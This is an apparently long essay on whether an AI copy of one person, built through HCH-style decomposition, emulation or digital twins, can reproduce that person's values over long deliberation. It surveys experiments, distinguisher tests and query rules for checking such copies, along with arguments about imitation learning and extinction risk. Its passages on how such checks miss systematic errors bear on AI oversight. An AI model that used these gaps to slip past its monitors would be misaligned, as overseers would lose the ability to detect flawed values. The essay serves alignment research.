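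Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the imitation-based form of the scheme and allows the model M to play the human's part some of the time, for example when M is confident. He says the result equals HCH only with a perfect predictor on all possible inputs, which would require unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. Real training falls short of this, and Hubinger gives no measure of how far short it can fall before the answers change.

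Maria's values enter mainly when somebody combines answers. Christiano and colleagues stress that their method has no outside measure of a good answer and relies only on how the human combines subanswers. They use the example of two designs for a city's public transport. One copy estimates the building costs, another looks for groups of riders whom a design serves badly, and then somebody has to weigh a badly served group against a cheaper tunnel. In the cattle question, one copy may report that slaughter causes a few seconds of pain, and another that a farmer would lose his living. H′ learns from the records how Maria weighs such things, and X is supposed to learn this along with everything else. Any flaw in her weighing, or in how H′ imitates it, can recur whenever somebody combines answers.

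### What the 2018 experiments tested

The experiments used five tasks from computer science. The instances of each task started at size 8 and grew to size 64 as X improved. The last column shows how many times the trainers called on H.

| Task | What X has to answer | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffling | Where does an item end up after up to 63 repetitions of a fixed shuffle? | 7,000 |
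| Chained definitions | What is the value of a variable that depends on other variables? | 6,000 |
| Labels in a forest | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps lead from one point of a network to another? | 24,000 |
| Pattern sums | What do the values of a function add up to, over all inputs that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |

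In the shuffling task, H splits a question about 40 repetitions into two questions about 20. H first asks where the item is after 20 repetitions, then where an item starting there ends up after 20 more. Those are split into questions about 10 repetitions, then 5, and H can answer the smallest questions just by looking at the shuffle. In the shortest-path task, H also checks the replies against each other and returns a question mark if they are inconsistent.

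Apart from such directly available facts, X never trained on correct answers. For comparison, the researchers trained a model of the same design directly on correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with, at worst, a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. It needed far fewer examples than direct training, which took tens of millions of correct answers.

A model that learns from a system built partly out of itself might easily have compounded its own mistakes, but in these runs it did not. X remained slightly less accurate than the system it imitated. That system was in turn slightly less accurate on questions of a given depth than X was on questions one step shallower, because one deep answer depends on several shallow answers being right.

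But H was a fixed program that Christiano and colleagues wrote for each task and used in place of a person, and they state that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". No task involved values. Each question had one correct answer and a known way of splitting it that always works, and the researchers could check X's accuracy because they had the answers. They couldn't do the same for a question like what Maria would think about cattle after two centuries, because nobody knows the answer.

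### Can a judgment formed over years come in pieces?

To build capable systems, iterated amplification needs to assume only that a human working with several copies of the model being trained does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues say that even ten copies that together do "10% better" than one would give a useful training signal. Twenty-five successive gains of that size would multiply to a more than tenfold improvement. They also point out that human organizations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, which copies trained only to solve the problem at hand should not have.

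An answer about values is better only if it is closer to what the original Maria would conclude after long reflection. A team of her copies can get better at arguing for a view without getting closer to that conclusion.

Supporters of HCH sometimes compare it to choosing where to live. One person could spend years researching the schools, rents and crime figures of every neighborhood in hundreds of towns, or many copies of that person could each research one neighborhood and pass their findings up the hierarchy. The comparison works as long as the person knows what they want from a town. But people also learn what they want by living somewhere, and someone who was sure they wanted a quiet place may discover after two winters there that they would rather have neighbors.

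Some of what a person learns this way is never written down. After years of arguing with the farmer, Maria can tell when he is defending his income and when he is describing an animal he knows, but she couldn't explain how in writing. A copy who has an hour and a transcript of the argument lacks that skill, and the copy above her gets only a summary of the transcript. Hubinger raises a related worry that a tree of people may be unable to reproduce flashes of insight. He answers that splitting questions only has to work for the people who supply the training data, and they can practice. Practice helps with capability, but it is a problem for anyone who wants the original's values, because a Maria who has spent months learning to break every question into ten parts may no longer approach moral questions as she used to.

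Yudkowsky's objection concerns ideas that take a long time to absorb. He imagines copies who start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, and asks how a system of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. A copy could grasp a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but he knows of no similar comparison that would explain the whole method, and doubts that people who don't understand calculus would come up with one. If the system succeeds anyway, he argues, its members must be carrying out steps without understanding what the steps accomplish together. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers letters in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese. Just as this man cannot use the letters to order the food he likes,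 good people inside the system cannot steer it by their values if none of them understands what it is doing.

Christiano accepted that a system of well-meaning parts can behave badly, and said his case had never assumed otherwise. He thought bad behavior came from particular pressures toward some unwanted goal, and he hoped to combine people in ways that add ability without adding those pressures. He also thought that humans, even with little time each, would "eventually converge to good enough answers", and he attributed his dispute with Yudkowsky to different beliefs about how far mental work can be split. He wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results, and trying them. Yudkowsky granted that a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do good things, but he had doubts about the version in which each Christiano has only one day.

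The same difficulty can arise with a moral argument that looks easy, such as the earlier claim that a cow has no plans for tomorrow, so a painless death does it no harm. Suppose Maria splits this argument among her copies. One looks into whether cattle plan ahead, another into whether death harms a creature only by frustrating its plans, a third into whether painless slaughter is possible, and so on. After an hour, each reports that her piece seems sound, and the Maria at the top accepts painless slaughter. The original Maria needed forty years to see the mistake in the argument. Ought describes this kind of failure, in which each person acts sensibly on what she sees but nobody sees the whole.

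Instead of waiting for somebody to stumble on the flaw, the tree can have 100,000 copies attack the argument from every side and pass up the best attack. A lot of mathematics works this way, since a proof may take years to find and an afternoon to check. Whether it works for Maria depends on why she needed the forty years. If she spent them searching for an objection that she would have accepted within an hour of seeing it, a large enough tree can replace them. But if she would have dismissed the right objection on the first day, and the forty years changed what she was able to take seriously, extra copies will not help, because each of them would dismiss it too.

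A change of character is the clearest example of this. Every copy in the tree starts the hour with Maria's loyalty to her father unchanged. A copy can read the memoirs of people who gave up meat, or estimate how she would change, and she might defer to that estimate, as people defer to a friend who has already been through a divorce. But there is little evidence about how Maria in particular would change until she has done so.

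Starting afresh each hour also keeps a copy from turning bitter in year sixty or being swayed by a clever companion, since each copy begins as the Maria whom the designers chose to trust. These restarts let HCH prevent some value drift, but they also prevent growth. Christiano sees a similar tension in how people use the system. A more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect her interests. He left open whether a prudent person can get both benefits.

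### What happened when people tried

Ought studied this question as *factored cognition*, the problem of when a group can do complex thinking if each member sees only a small part. In its early experiments, people split up the tasks. By October 2019, they were instead splitting up the evaluation of an expert's work, which should be easier, and more than 60 participants were putting in over 150 hours a week. The judges in these experiments could read no more than 650 characters, about a short paragraph. Ought also had language models do the splitting, and reached 30 percent accuracy on a set of complex web questions.

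The best-known result comes from *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020). The researchers wrote short arguments for claims about movie reviews, some valid and some not, and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. Participants caught some of the false claims by spotting an implausible step, but they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid. The researchers called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps, though they expected it to improve with larger argument trees, more kinds of evidence and different instructions. Wei Dai, who found the results inconclusive and could see no later update, asked whether this had been Ought's final one on the subject.

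Different people produced those disagreements, and copies of one person would probably disagree less. Their agreement would also be less informative, because copies can share a blind spot. A movie review is an easy case, since anyone can check a claim against the whole text. Trouble at five steps on such material is evidence that a seven-level tree would have trouble with a moral judgment, but it is weak evidence because Ought worked with small trees and little automatic help.

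Other volunteers in 2020 tried to solve mathematics problems in relay, each working briefly and then leaving the problem to the next. In the discussion of *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a participant recalled a problem about prime numbers where one intermediate step was a fast test for whether a number is prime. Somebody could program that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. A good split produces self-contained tasks like this one, whose results the next person can use without knowing how they were obtained, but working out what a cow loses by dying is not self-contained in this way.

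In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried splitting at a larger scale. They trained a model to summarize whole novels by summarizing short passages, then summarizing the summaries, until a single summary remained. People could judge each small step without having read the book. The results were sensible and, for about one book in twenty, as good as human summaries. But this process can easily lose a detail in chapter 2 that becomes important in chapter 30, because the model summarizes chapter 2 without access to the later chapters. Maria's copies have the same problem with her father's shop. Their task is also harder than summarizing a novel, because they have to reach a conclusion that doesn't exist yet.

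Researchers still use decomposition, mostly to help people supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for one person to judge. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) traces iterated amplification, the book summaries, and 2025 work on factored cognition by Sandoval and Rushing to decomposition. It also cites evidence that splitting questions can make a model's stated reasoning more faithful. Supervision is a smaller job than the one Christiano gave HCH, because a supervisor has to recognize a bad answer today, while the people in an HCH tree have to work out what one of them would believe after deliberating for a very long time. Both depend on the judgment of the person at each node, and in any system that could be built, a model of that person makes most of the judgments.

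## How accurate must the copy of the person be?

No copy of Maria will do exactly what she does, because the brain is almost certainly chaotic. Tiny differences in its state grow until they change what happens next, so even a superb emulation would soon choose different words from hers. In *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky (2016) starts from this point and asks which differences are acceptable in a copy.

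### Close enough for what?

Yudkowsky calls a simulation *adequate* if using it in place of the real process loses almost none of the expected value. Write D for the real process, S for the simulation, and ε for the small loss that the designers are willing to accept:

E[value from using D] − E[value from using S] ≤ ε.

A copy of Maria is still accurate enough if it hums different tunes than she does, but not if a slight error in its model of serotonin, one of the brain's signaling chemicals, has turned it into a psychopath.

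Applying this standard requires a value judgment, because somebody has to decide what the simulation is for and how good each result would be. Defining accuracy by the brain's "function" requires one too. A brain computes thoughts, but in a sense it also computes whether the total number of synapse activations so far is odd or even. Nobody minds if a copy gets that wrong, but physics doesn't determine that thoughts are what the copy should preserve.

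The standard is even harder to apply to Maria's copy, because the loss is measured by the same values the copy is supposed to find.

Yudkowsky hoped for a stricter test that would require less judgment, which he called *faithful* simulation. It would rule out the serotonin skew and many harmless changes, but still allow a program that leaves out individual quarks and runs fast enough to be worthwhile. The AI should be able to apply the test without running whole people, because running millions of candidate brains for ten seconds each could amount to creating and killing millions of people. He therefore preferred that the AI check neurons and synapses, up to perhaps two interacting columns of cortex, and infer from these that the whole brain is sound.

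A check on small parts can miss an error that all of them share. Suppose the amount of serotonin a synapse releases naturally varies by 10 percent each time, and every simulated synapse releases 1 percent too much. The error would be hard to detect at any single synapse because the natural variation is so much larger. Random errors would mostly cancel across billions of synapses, but these wouldn't because they are all in the same direction. Averaging over many synapses would reveal the error, but only if somebody thought to average serotonin. An error confined to the cells that matter for guilt, for example, would need a more specific check, and somebody would have to know what those cells do to choose the right one.

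An emulation could keep running without breaking down and still make different decisions from the original person. A brain presumably uses feedback to keep its thinking stable, and the same feedback might suppress small errors in a good emulation. That gives some reason to hope that any emulation that doesn't break down within minutes will stay on course. But tired or mildly drunk people are stable too, and they make decisions they would not otherwise make. A copy could be permanently in a similar state.

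### Telling the copy from the original

In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, Christiano suggested judging a copy by its behavior. One AI, the *modeler*, builds the copy. A second AI of equal ability, the *distinguisher*, sees responses and guesses whether they came from Maria or the copy. The modeler tries to fool it. Researchers have used similar contests to train programs that generate images.

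Chaos is no longer a problem here, because the copy only has to give each response as often as Maria would. If she orders beef on six evenings out of ten, so should the copy, but they need not agree on any particular evening. When half the responses come from each of them, the best possible distinguisher is right with probability

1/2 + d/2,

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that Maria and the copy give to any set of outcomes. If d is 0, the distinguisher can only toss a coin.

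The value of d depends on which situations the test includes. If one test situation in 10,000 is a visit to a slaughterhouse, and the copy always reacts differently from Maria there but matches her perfectly everywhere else, then d is 0.0001 and the best distinguisher is right 50.005 percent of the time. The modeler therefore gains almost nothing by correcting the fault. But if there is reason to suspect that Maria and the copy differ at the slaughterhouse, a distinguisher that can choose the situations can test both of them there and be right every time.

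Christiano thought that a powerful AI would probably find it easy to learn to detect important differences. He expected Yudkowsky to regard this as far too hard to count on. Christiano's optimism seems reasonable for situations that testers can arrange, since an able distinguisher with information about Maria's unease would probably choose a slaughterhouse visit as a test. The real Maria would have to go too, so that her response could be compared with the copy's. She could do that next Tuesday, but she can't spend 150 years arguing about cattle before being tested, so there are no genuine responses to sample for late stages of the deliberation.

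Christiano also considered letting the distinguisher request simulated measurements of the copy's brain, though he doubted this would help much. The measurements might reveal some internal differences before they affect behavior, but someone would still have to know which differences will matter a century later.

Testers could check HCH more thoroughly, because they could record Maria working for an hour and compare her work with the copy's. They would still have to guess which questions will come up deep in the tree.

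A test that compares all behavior would also penalize the copy for making different spelling mistakes from the human's. In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, jessicat (2016) proposed giving more weight to the aspects of behavior that people care about. For example, if the task is to write down a number, the score could depend partly on whether the copy's numbers have the same average and spread as the human's. Choosing these aspects is another value judgment. jessicat was also unsure how safe such training would be, because the copy might do something dangerous wherever it doesn't work as a human would.

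It is hard to know in advance which details of a person a copy can omit. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 proposal by the AI researcher Michael Cohen, Wei Dai worried that an imitator would waste effort on irrelevant quirks, such as an old memory, triggered by an image, that sways a decision. The sight of a butcher's counter affects Maria in this way, and her thinking about beef changed when she noticed its effect on her judgment. A modeler who removed the quirk to save computation would also remove something Maria needed to discover.

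### Are human minds too fragile to copy?

Starting from a model of a person makes sense only if a mind is easier to specify than its values. *Human Minds are Fragile*, a LessWrong post, challenges this assumption with examples of small physical changes that alter people drastically. A little LSD can convince someone that the world will end in four hours. Losing part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, can make a person's moral judgments extremely utilitarian. A magnetic disturbance of the amygdalas, which are involved in fear and aggression, supposedly turns someone into a would-be serial killer. If such small changes can alter someone's morality, a slightly wrong model of Maria might not share her morals.

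Commenters found some of this evidence weak. Magnetic stimulation can make particular finger muscles twitch and briefly stop a person speaking, but nobody in the discussion cited a study in which it made anyone murderous. Even if many serial killers have damaged amygdalas, most people with damaged amygdalas may never kill anyone. One commenter said doctors are still bad at predicting how a known brain injury will affect a particular patient. Another was more struck by how resilient brains are compared with a computer whose memory is randomly changed. Some small changes to a brain do have terrible effects, but the examples don't show how often an ordinary modeling error would.

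Christiano accepted that a slightly wrong simulation would make bad predictions, but argued that this makes a person *easier* to specify. If small errors in a model cause large errors in its predictions, observers can quickly rule out the wrong models. He also thought that sensitivity to physical damage had little to do with prediction. Flipping random bits would wreck a computer, but someone predicting the computer can ignore this unless they expect bits to flip.

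Suppose the real Maria comforts a crying stranger 90 percent of the time, and a damaged model of her predicts 10 percent. About four observations will typically favor the correct model by 1,000 to 1. If she does it 60 percent of the time and the damaged model predicts 59 percent, reaching the same odds takes about 33,000 observations. Christiano's argument therefore works very well for ruling out a copy that has become a psychopath, but poorly for ruling out slight differences, and it does not apply to traits that had no effect on anything Maria did while someone was recording her.

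His second defense was to rely less on the model. He suggested that designers use a rough description of a person only to point the AI toward an instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want", and have the AI ask people when it needs to know what they want. Even a poor copy of Maria would probably recommend asking Maria. Asking her prevents many errors while she is there to answer, but she cannot yet answer a question that would take her two centuries to settle.

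### Asking the real person when in doubt

In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen proposes a rule for when a program that imitates humans should ask them to act. Households of people take turns at a computer while the program learns to predict what they type. The program weights many possible models of the household by how well each has predicted so far. Before each action, it calculates how much it expects to learn from seeing what the humans choose. If that amount is above a threshold ε, the humans act; otherwise, the program acts for them.

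The rule comes with a guarantee. Let w_m be the weight of model m, P_m the model's prediction of the next action, and P̄ the weighted average of all the predictions. The expected gain in knowledge is

G = Σ w_m · KL(P_m ‖ P̄).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly P̄ predicts if P_m is correct. It is never negative, so the term for the true model cannot be larger than the whole sum. Whenever the program acts alone, G is at most ε, and therefore

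KL(P_true ‖ P̄) ≤ ε / w_true.

If ε is 0.0001 and the true model has a weight of 0.01, the divergence is at most 0.01. A standard inequality then keeps d, the difference that the distinguisher looks for, below about 0.07. But if the true model has a weight of one in a million, the limit on the divergence rises to 100, which is too high to be useful. If the program's set of models doesn't include the true one, the true model has zero weight and there is no guarantee. The guarantee also covers only one action at a time.

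Wei Dai pointed out that fast copies see far more than the real humans have time to read. Cohen withdrew his suggestion that the copies could learn new skills from a textbook, but thought they could still do other useful work if the humans reviewed only the last hundred or so actions and observations. This is a severe limit for a long deliberation. A century in, the program might stop and ask Maria what to do next, but the living Maria can only give her present reaction to a few pages of transcript.

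Wei Dai also asked what happens when the records leave out part of a person's past. A copy that has to talk about its childhood may make up plausible memories, and he wondered whether it might later realize they were false and panic. Maria's letters barely mention her father, so if someone asks her copy about his job, it might say he was a schoolteacher. A distinguisher with access only to the letters would not detect the error. The copy could spend years examining its loyalties without learning about the butcher's shop. A long interview with Maria would fill this gap if the interviewer thought to ask about her father.

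A copy might also discover that it is a copy. Cohen replied that it would suspect this whenever a real person who saw the same things would. If the original humans were well adjusted, he did not expect a catastrophe, however strange the situation became. Wei Dai objected that copies in this position would be far from anything in the training data, so the designers would have to rely on the program to generalize correctly.

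Cohen thought that moderate errors in a copy's values were not very dangerous. He reasoned that a model of a human would have to be extremely wrong to care nothing for human life, that people pursue their goals lazily and with common sense, and that the operators would keep control. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and finds fault with all of them. Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, avoiding extinction is a much weaker requirement than matching Maria. A copy that endorses painless slaughter is no threat to humanity, but its answer is still far from the one she would reach.

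Cohen also argued that a copy would not understand how its values differed from Maria's, because it would need to contain a more accurate model of her than the one it was running on. This makes the copy less likely to work against her deliberately, but it also means that asking the copy about its errors probably won't reveal them.

### Copying how a person changes

As Wyeth acknowledged, even a copy that is perfect on the day of the scan also needs Maria's way of learning from experience.

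The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that imitation can produce a copy that keeps learning as the person would. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) imagines a person called Joe who spends a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. He thinks language models are good at imitating Joe both before and after that month. He doesn't think they can imitate how Joe learns, at least not well enough to predict Joe after he has spent years building a new field that is absent from the training data.

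His main example is a program that learns the video game Breakout by adjusting its *weights*, the numbers that determine its behavior, over a million steps. Suppose trainers teach a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict every move the program makes during this process, and then freeze the transformer's weights. To continue where the program left off, the transformer would have to reproduce, without changing its weights, improvements that the program made by changing its own. An ideal learner that searched through every possible program would eventually find the game-playing program itself, but a transformer can only find the closest approximation it can express. In the terms of Cohen's guarantee, the true model may have a probability of zero.

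One commenter replied that a model can write notes to itself and use them later, as present systems already do. Byrnes answered with another thought experiment, in which a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed and then given linear algebra textbooks. Its weights stay fixed, so each time it produces a word, it has to make sense of the books and its own notes in a limited number of processing steps. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and he thinks the model would run out of steps before it got through them all. The commenter thought that further training might teach models to write explanations that suit their own way of reading. Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes says he is not predicting that language models will stay limited. He expects somebody to invent proper continual learning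 eventually, but he thinks it will come from a learning algorithm that somebody has programmed rather than from imitation.

For Maria's copy, the dispute is about whether ten years without beef would change the copy itself or only add to its notes. A copy with fixed weights could read in its notes that it had stopped missing beef in year six. But its first reaction to a steak would still be the same as on the day of the scan, unless the notes could somehow have the same effect as a change in character.

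Byrnes had raised this objection in 2025 against an earlier proposal by Wyeth, in which a person takes advice from a slightly smarter AI and a program then learns to imitate the two of them. He argued that imitation would give only a snapshot of them. If the designers added a separate method of learning, the copy could improve, but its later values would depend on that method too. His example was a Pac-Man player that learns from people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning by trying to increase its score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

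Wyeth answered that he wanted better imitation algorithms that stay faithful for longer, not a second objective. He argued that since humans learn, a sufficiently good imitation of a human would learn the way humans do. They tested their disagreement on AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. They considered whether a transformer that had studied AlphaZero's progress from beginner to grandmaster could continue alone, with fixed weights, to a level far beyond any human. Both thought that no current system could. Wyeth expected that a future imitator could do it if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero had.

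They came closer to agreement when Byrnes restated the plan. Designers would define a large family of learning algorithms that includes the human one, then use recordings of a person to find the member that matches. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle, but he notes that in practice even ambitious searches for learning algorithms have covered only about 100 bits' worth of choices, far less than the information in such an algorithm's source code.

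The recordings might also be too short to identify the right member of the family. Suppose the shock of the slaughterhouse loses half its force every 20 years for Maria and every 15 for her copy. After a month she retains 99.7 percent of it and the copy 99.6 percent, a difference that no interview would detect. After 40 years she retains 25 percent and the copy 16 percent. If her next change of mind requires a fifth of the original shock, only Maria will change her mind. Testers could measure the rate better by following her for several years, but they would also have to measure everything else in her that changes slowly.

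Byrnes asked Wyeth why, if they could make such a copy, they shouldn't run a million copies at a hundred times human speed. Wyeth replied that it may be hard to imitate a human faithfully for 1,000 years, and that the right answer is unclear because nobody has lived that long.

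## How closely do present models reproduce a given person's values?

The copies that researchers can test today are much cruder than the one Wyeth wants to train. Most are *digital twins*, which are language models prompted with a long record of one person, such as an interview or several hundred survey answers, and instructed to answer as that person would. Researchers then ask the twin and the person the same questions and compare their answers.

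For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money, and two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the first AI twins built from these interviews reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) puts twins built only from a person's demographics at about 70 percent on the same scale.

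### What a score of 0.85 means

Suppose Daniel, an invented participant, answers 100 questions. Two weeks later he gives the same answer to 80 of them. A model that matches 68 of his original answers scores

68 / 80 = 0.85.

Dividing by 80 makes sense because Daniel himself can't match all 100. But a score of 0.85 doesn't mean the model has 85 percent of his values. If 10 of its 68 matches are among the 20 answers he later changed, it missed 22 of the 80 answers he stood by.

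A model can also agree with Daniel more often than he agrees with himself. Say he answers yes to some question nine times in ten. Two of his answers then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A model that always answers yes agrees with him 90 percent of the time and scores 0.90/0.82 = 1.10, while a copy that varies exactly as he does scores 1.00. Only the copy would pass the distinguisher's test, even though it scores lower.

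A larger problem is that people agree about a lot. Park and colleagues have rerun their twins on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compared them with a method that assigns everyone the sample's most common answer. The last column below shows how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency each method closes.

| What the prediction uses | Agreement with the person | Divided by the person's own consistency | Share of the distance covered |
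|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Interview and surveys, after training on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

A method that uses no information about the individual therefore scores 0.75. The twins built from an interview and surveys clearly capture something about individuals, since their answers match their own person's 73 percent of the time and match those of a twin not based on any specific person only 64 percent of the time. Further training helps, but it requires other people's answers to the question being predicted, which nobody can collect for a conclusion that people would reach only after two centuries.

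The two-week gap between tests is also short. Most survey answers in the study were more consistent than answers to the same questions in panels that returned to people after two years. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. A longer gap between tests would lower people's consistency and raise the twins' scores without making any twin better. Some of the changes in people's answers would be noise, but others would be the kind of growth that a copy of Maria is supposed to reproduce.

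### Facts, attitudes and choices that cost money

The General Social Survey mixes questions about values with questions about circumstances. For example, one participant mentioned being enrolled in school, and the model could infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A correct answer about having a supervisor counts as much toward the model's score as one about religion or the role of government. Park and colleagues found that interviews contained the answers to about one in ten questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Interviews helped most with questions about background, work, religion, class and well-being, while survey answers helped most with questions about attitudes, presumably because one attitude is good evidence of another.

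*AI and My Values* (2026) tested values more directly. A language model inferred 19 basic values from a person's casual chats, and the researchers compared its ratings with the person's own on a six-point scale. The ratings agreed exactly 30.1 percent of the time and came within one point 63.6 percent of the time. Random guesses would be exactly right about 17 percent of the time and within one point a third to a half of the time, so the chats did contain some information about the person's values. The model did worse on values that had never come up, and Maria's chats would not mention her father, for the same reason that her letters don't.

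Some figures for moral judgments are much higher. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. But this result is about people as a group. If Maria and her vegan friend disagree about slaughter, even a perfect prediction of the average rating wouldn't show how their views differ.

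The games came closest to testing what people do about their values. In one, a player divides money with somebody who has no say, and in another, players decide how much to pay into a common pot. With choices scaled from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for twins that had the two-hour interview and surveys, 0.27 for twins with only demographics, and 0.28 for guessing the average choice for everybody. The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 after two weeks. The interview and surveys had not helped the model predict how generous a particular person would be. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their values may not capture how they act when money or reputation is involved. A copy of Maria that learns mainly from what she says about herself could have the same fault.

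### New questions

The other large source of twins is Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions over four rounds. Only a small share of the questions concern values. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) counts 279 from personality tests, 85 that measure cognitive ability and 40 about prices. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the first twins built from the dataset were 71.7 percent accurate, which is 87.7 percent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. It also reports that these twins reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects that researchers looked for.

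Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring by algorithm and willingness to share articles. They measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's, relative to the length of the scale. Twins with the full record scored 0.748, twins with only demographics 0.746, and a model with no information about the person 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629.

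They also checked whether the twins ranked people correctly, so that people who gave higher answers had twins who did too. The average correlation was 0.20 with the full record, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal information. This is a harder test than checking whether a twin's answers rise and fall with one person's across many questions, because giving an average person's answers would do fairly well at that. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) measures the two correlations separately for this reason. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that when personality was predicted from people's writing, a low average error often came from predictions that stayed close to the typical person.

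Peng and colleagues' results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues. The two teams used different models, but that probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got their best results from the older GPT-4.1. The teams also set different tasks. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers from an interview about the person's life and other answers to the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues predicted reactions to new material from a record heavy on personality and reasoning tests. A long deliberation consists largely of reactions to new material, so Peng and colleagues' results are probably the better guide to how a twin of Maria would do in one.

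### Errors in the same direction

Several of the twins' known errors are systematic, so averaging over more twins, or over the copies in an HCH tree, would not remove them. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more inclined than their originals to believe that people are fair and can be trusted. They were also more willing to pay taxes for everyone's health care, more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and more likely to give socially desirable answers. They knew more and reasoned better than their originals. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, their answers varied less than people's did.

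*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) cites research in which language models, by default, often put universalism (concern for the welfare of all) and independent thought ahead of power and tradition. Maria's loyalty to her father has a lot to do with tradition, so a copy of her with these priorities might give up beef sooner than she would, without working through the loyalty that held her back. The copy could then agree with her about cattle but disagree on the next ten questions.

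Better data removes some of these errors. Peng and colleagues had found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Park and colleagues used interviews and surveys, and found accuracy gaps by education and income no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency, and almost no lean toward liberal or conservative answers. But their twins' attitudes still followed political ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 among the participants. Real people more often hold views that don't usually go together. Maria, for example, is a butcher's daughter who is uneasy about beef. A twin may leave out her unease or her loyalty, and her change of mind depended on both.

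### Does the character last?

A twin that matches its original on a questionnaire might not do so after a long conversation. The most direct evidence concerns the helpful-assistant character that companies give their models. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a 2024 study found significant drift within eight rounds when a Llama 2 model talked to itself. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked three later models and found drift most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and very little in those about coding. Long coding jobs may be different, since 17 of 23 models in *ContextEcho* (2026) drifted by at least 0.30 on the benchmark's scale, largely in tone and self-presentation.

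Drift in tone is different from drift in values, and the assistant is not a copy of a particular person. But training reinforces the assistant's character, while a twin usually has only its prompt to keep it in character. The assistant also drifts most on the subjects that Maria's copy would spend its time on.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, measured opinions directly. They gave language models the profiles of Korean citizens and had them debate policy questions in groups of six for three rounds. Between 35 and 50 percent of the agents changed sides. The researchers then ran the same agents alone, with each seeing only its own earlier statements, and the groups' final opinions were nearly the same. On six of seven questions, it also made little difference whether a group began united on one side, united on the other or evenly split.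 Most of the movement was toward a position that the model favored, regardless of the agent's starting opinion or what the others said.

Repeating an agent's starting position to it in one line sharply reduced drift, but the agent then mostly keeps whatever position it is given. With or without the reminder, the agent does not revise its position the way a person does, and a copy meant to deliberate needs to be able to do that.

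### Do twins change their minds when people do?

Jang and colleagues simulated the deliberations of a 2017 South Korean panel on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among the real people who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0 percent in the first survey, 59.3 percent after the panel had studied the subject and 59.2 percent after a three-day session. The researchers built 498 agents from the records of respondents to the first survey and gave each one five facts, such as age, occupation and party. Depending on the model, 29 to 89 percent of the agents favored resuming at the start. Debate moved that share by up to 18 points, and with all six models most agents ended up in favor of stopping construction.

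The researchers also gave each agent an argument against its current position and varied who had supposedly made it. Agents changed sides less often when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. When it was attributed to the agent itself in its previous turn, 81 to 93 percent changed sides. This would be a serious weakness in a design like Leake's, where each Maria starts from notes that she believes an earlier Maria wrote, because a real person can read her old notes and think she was wrong.

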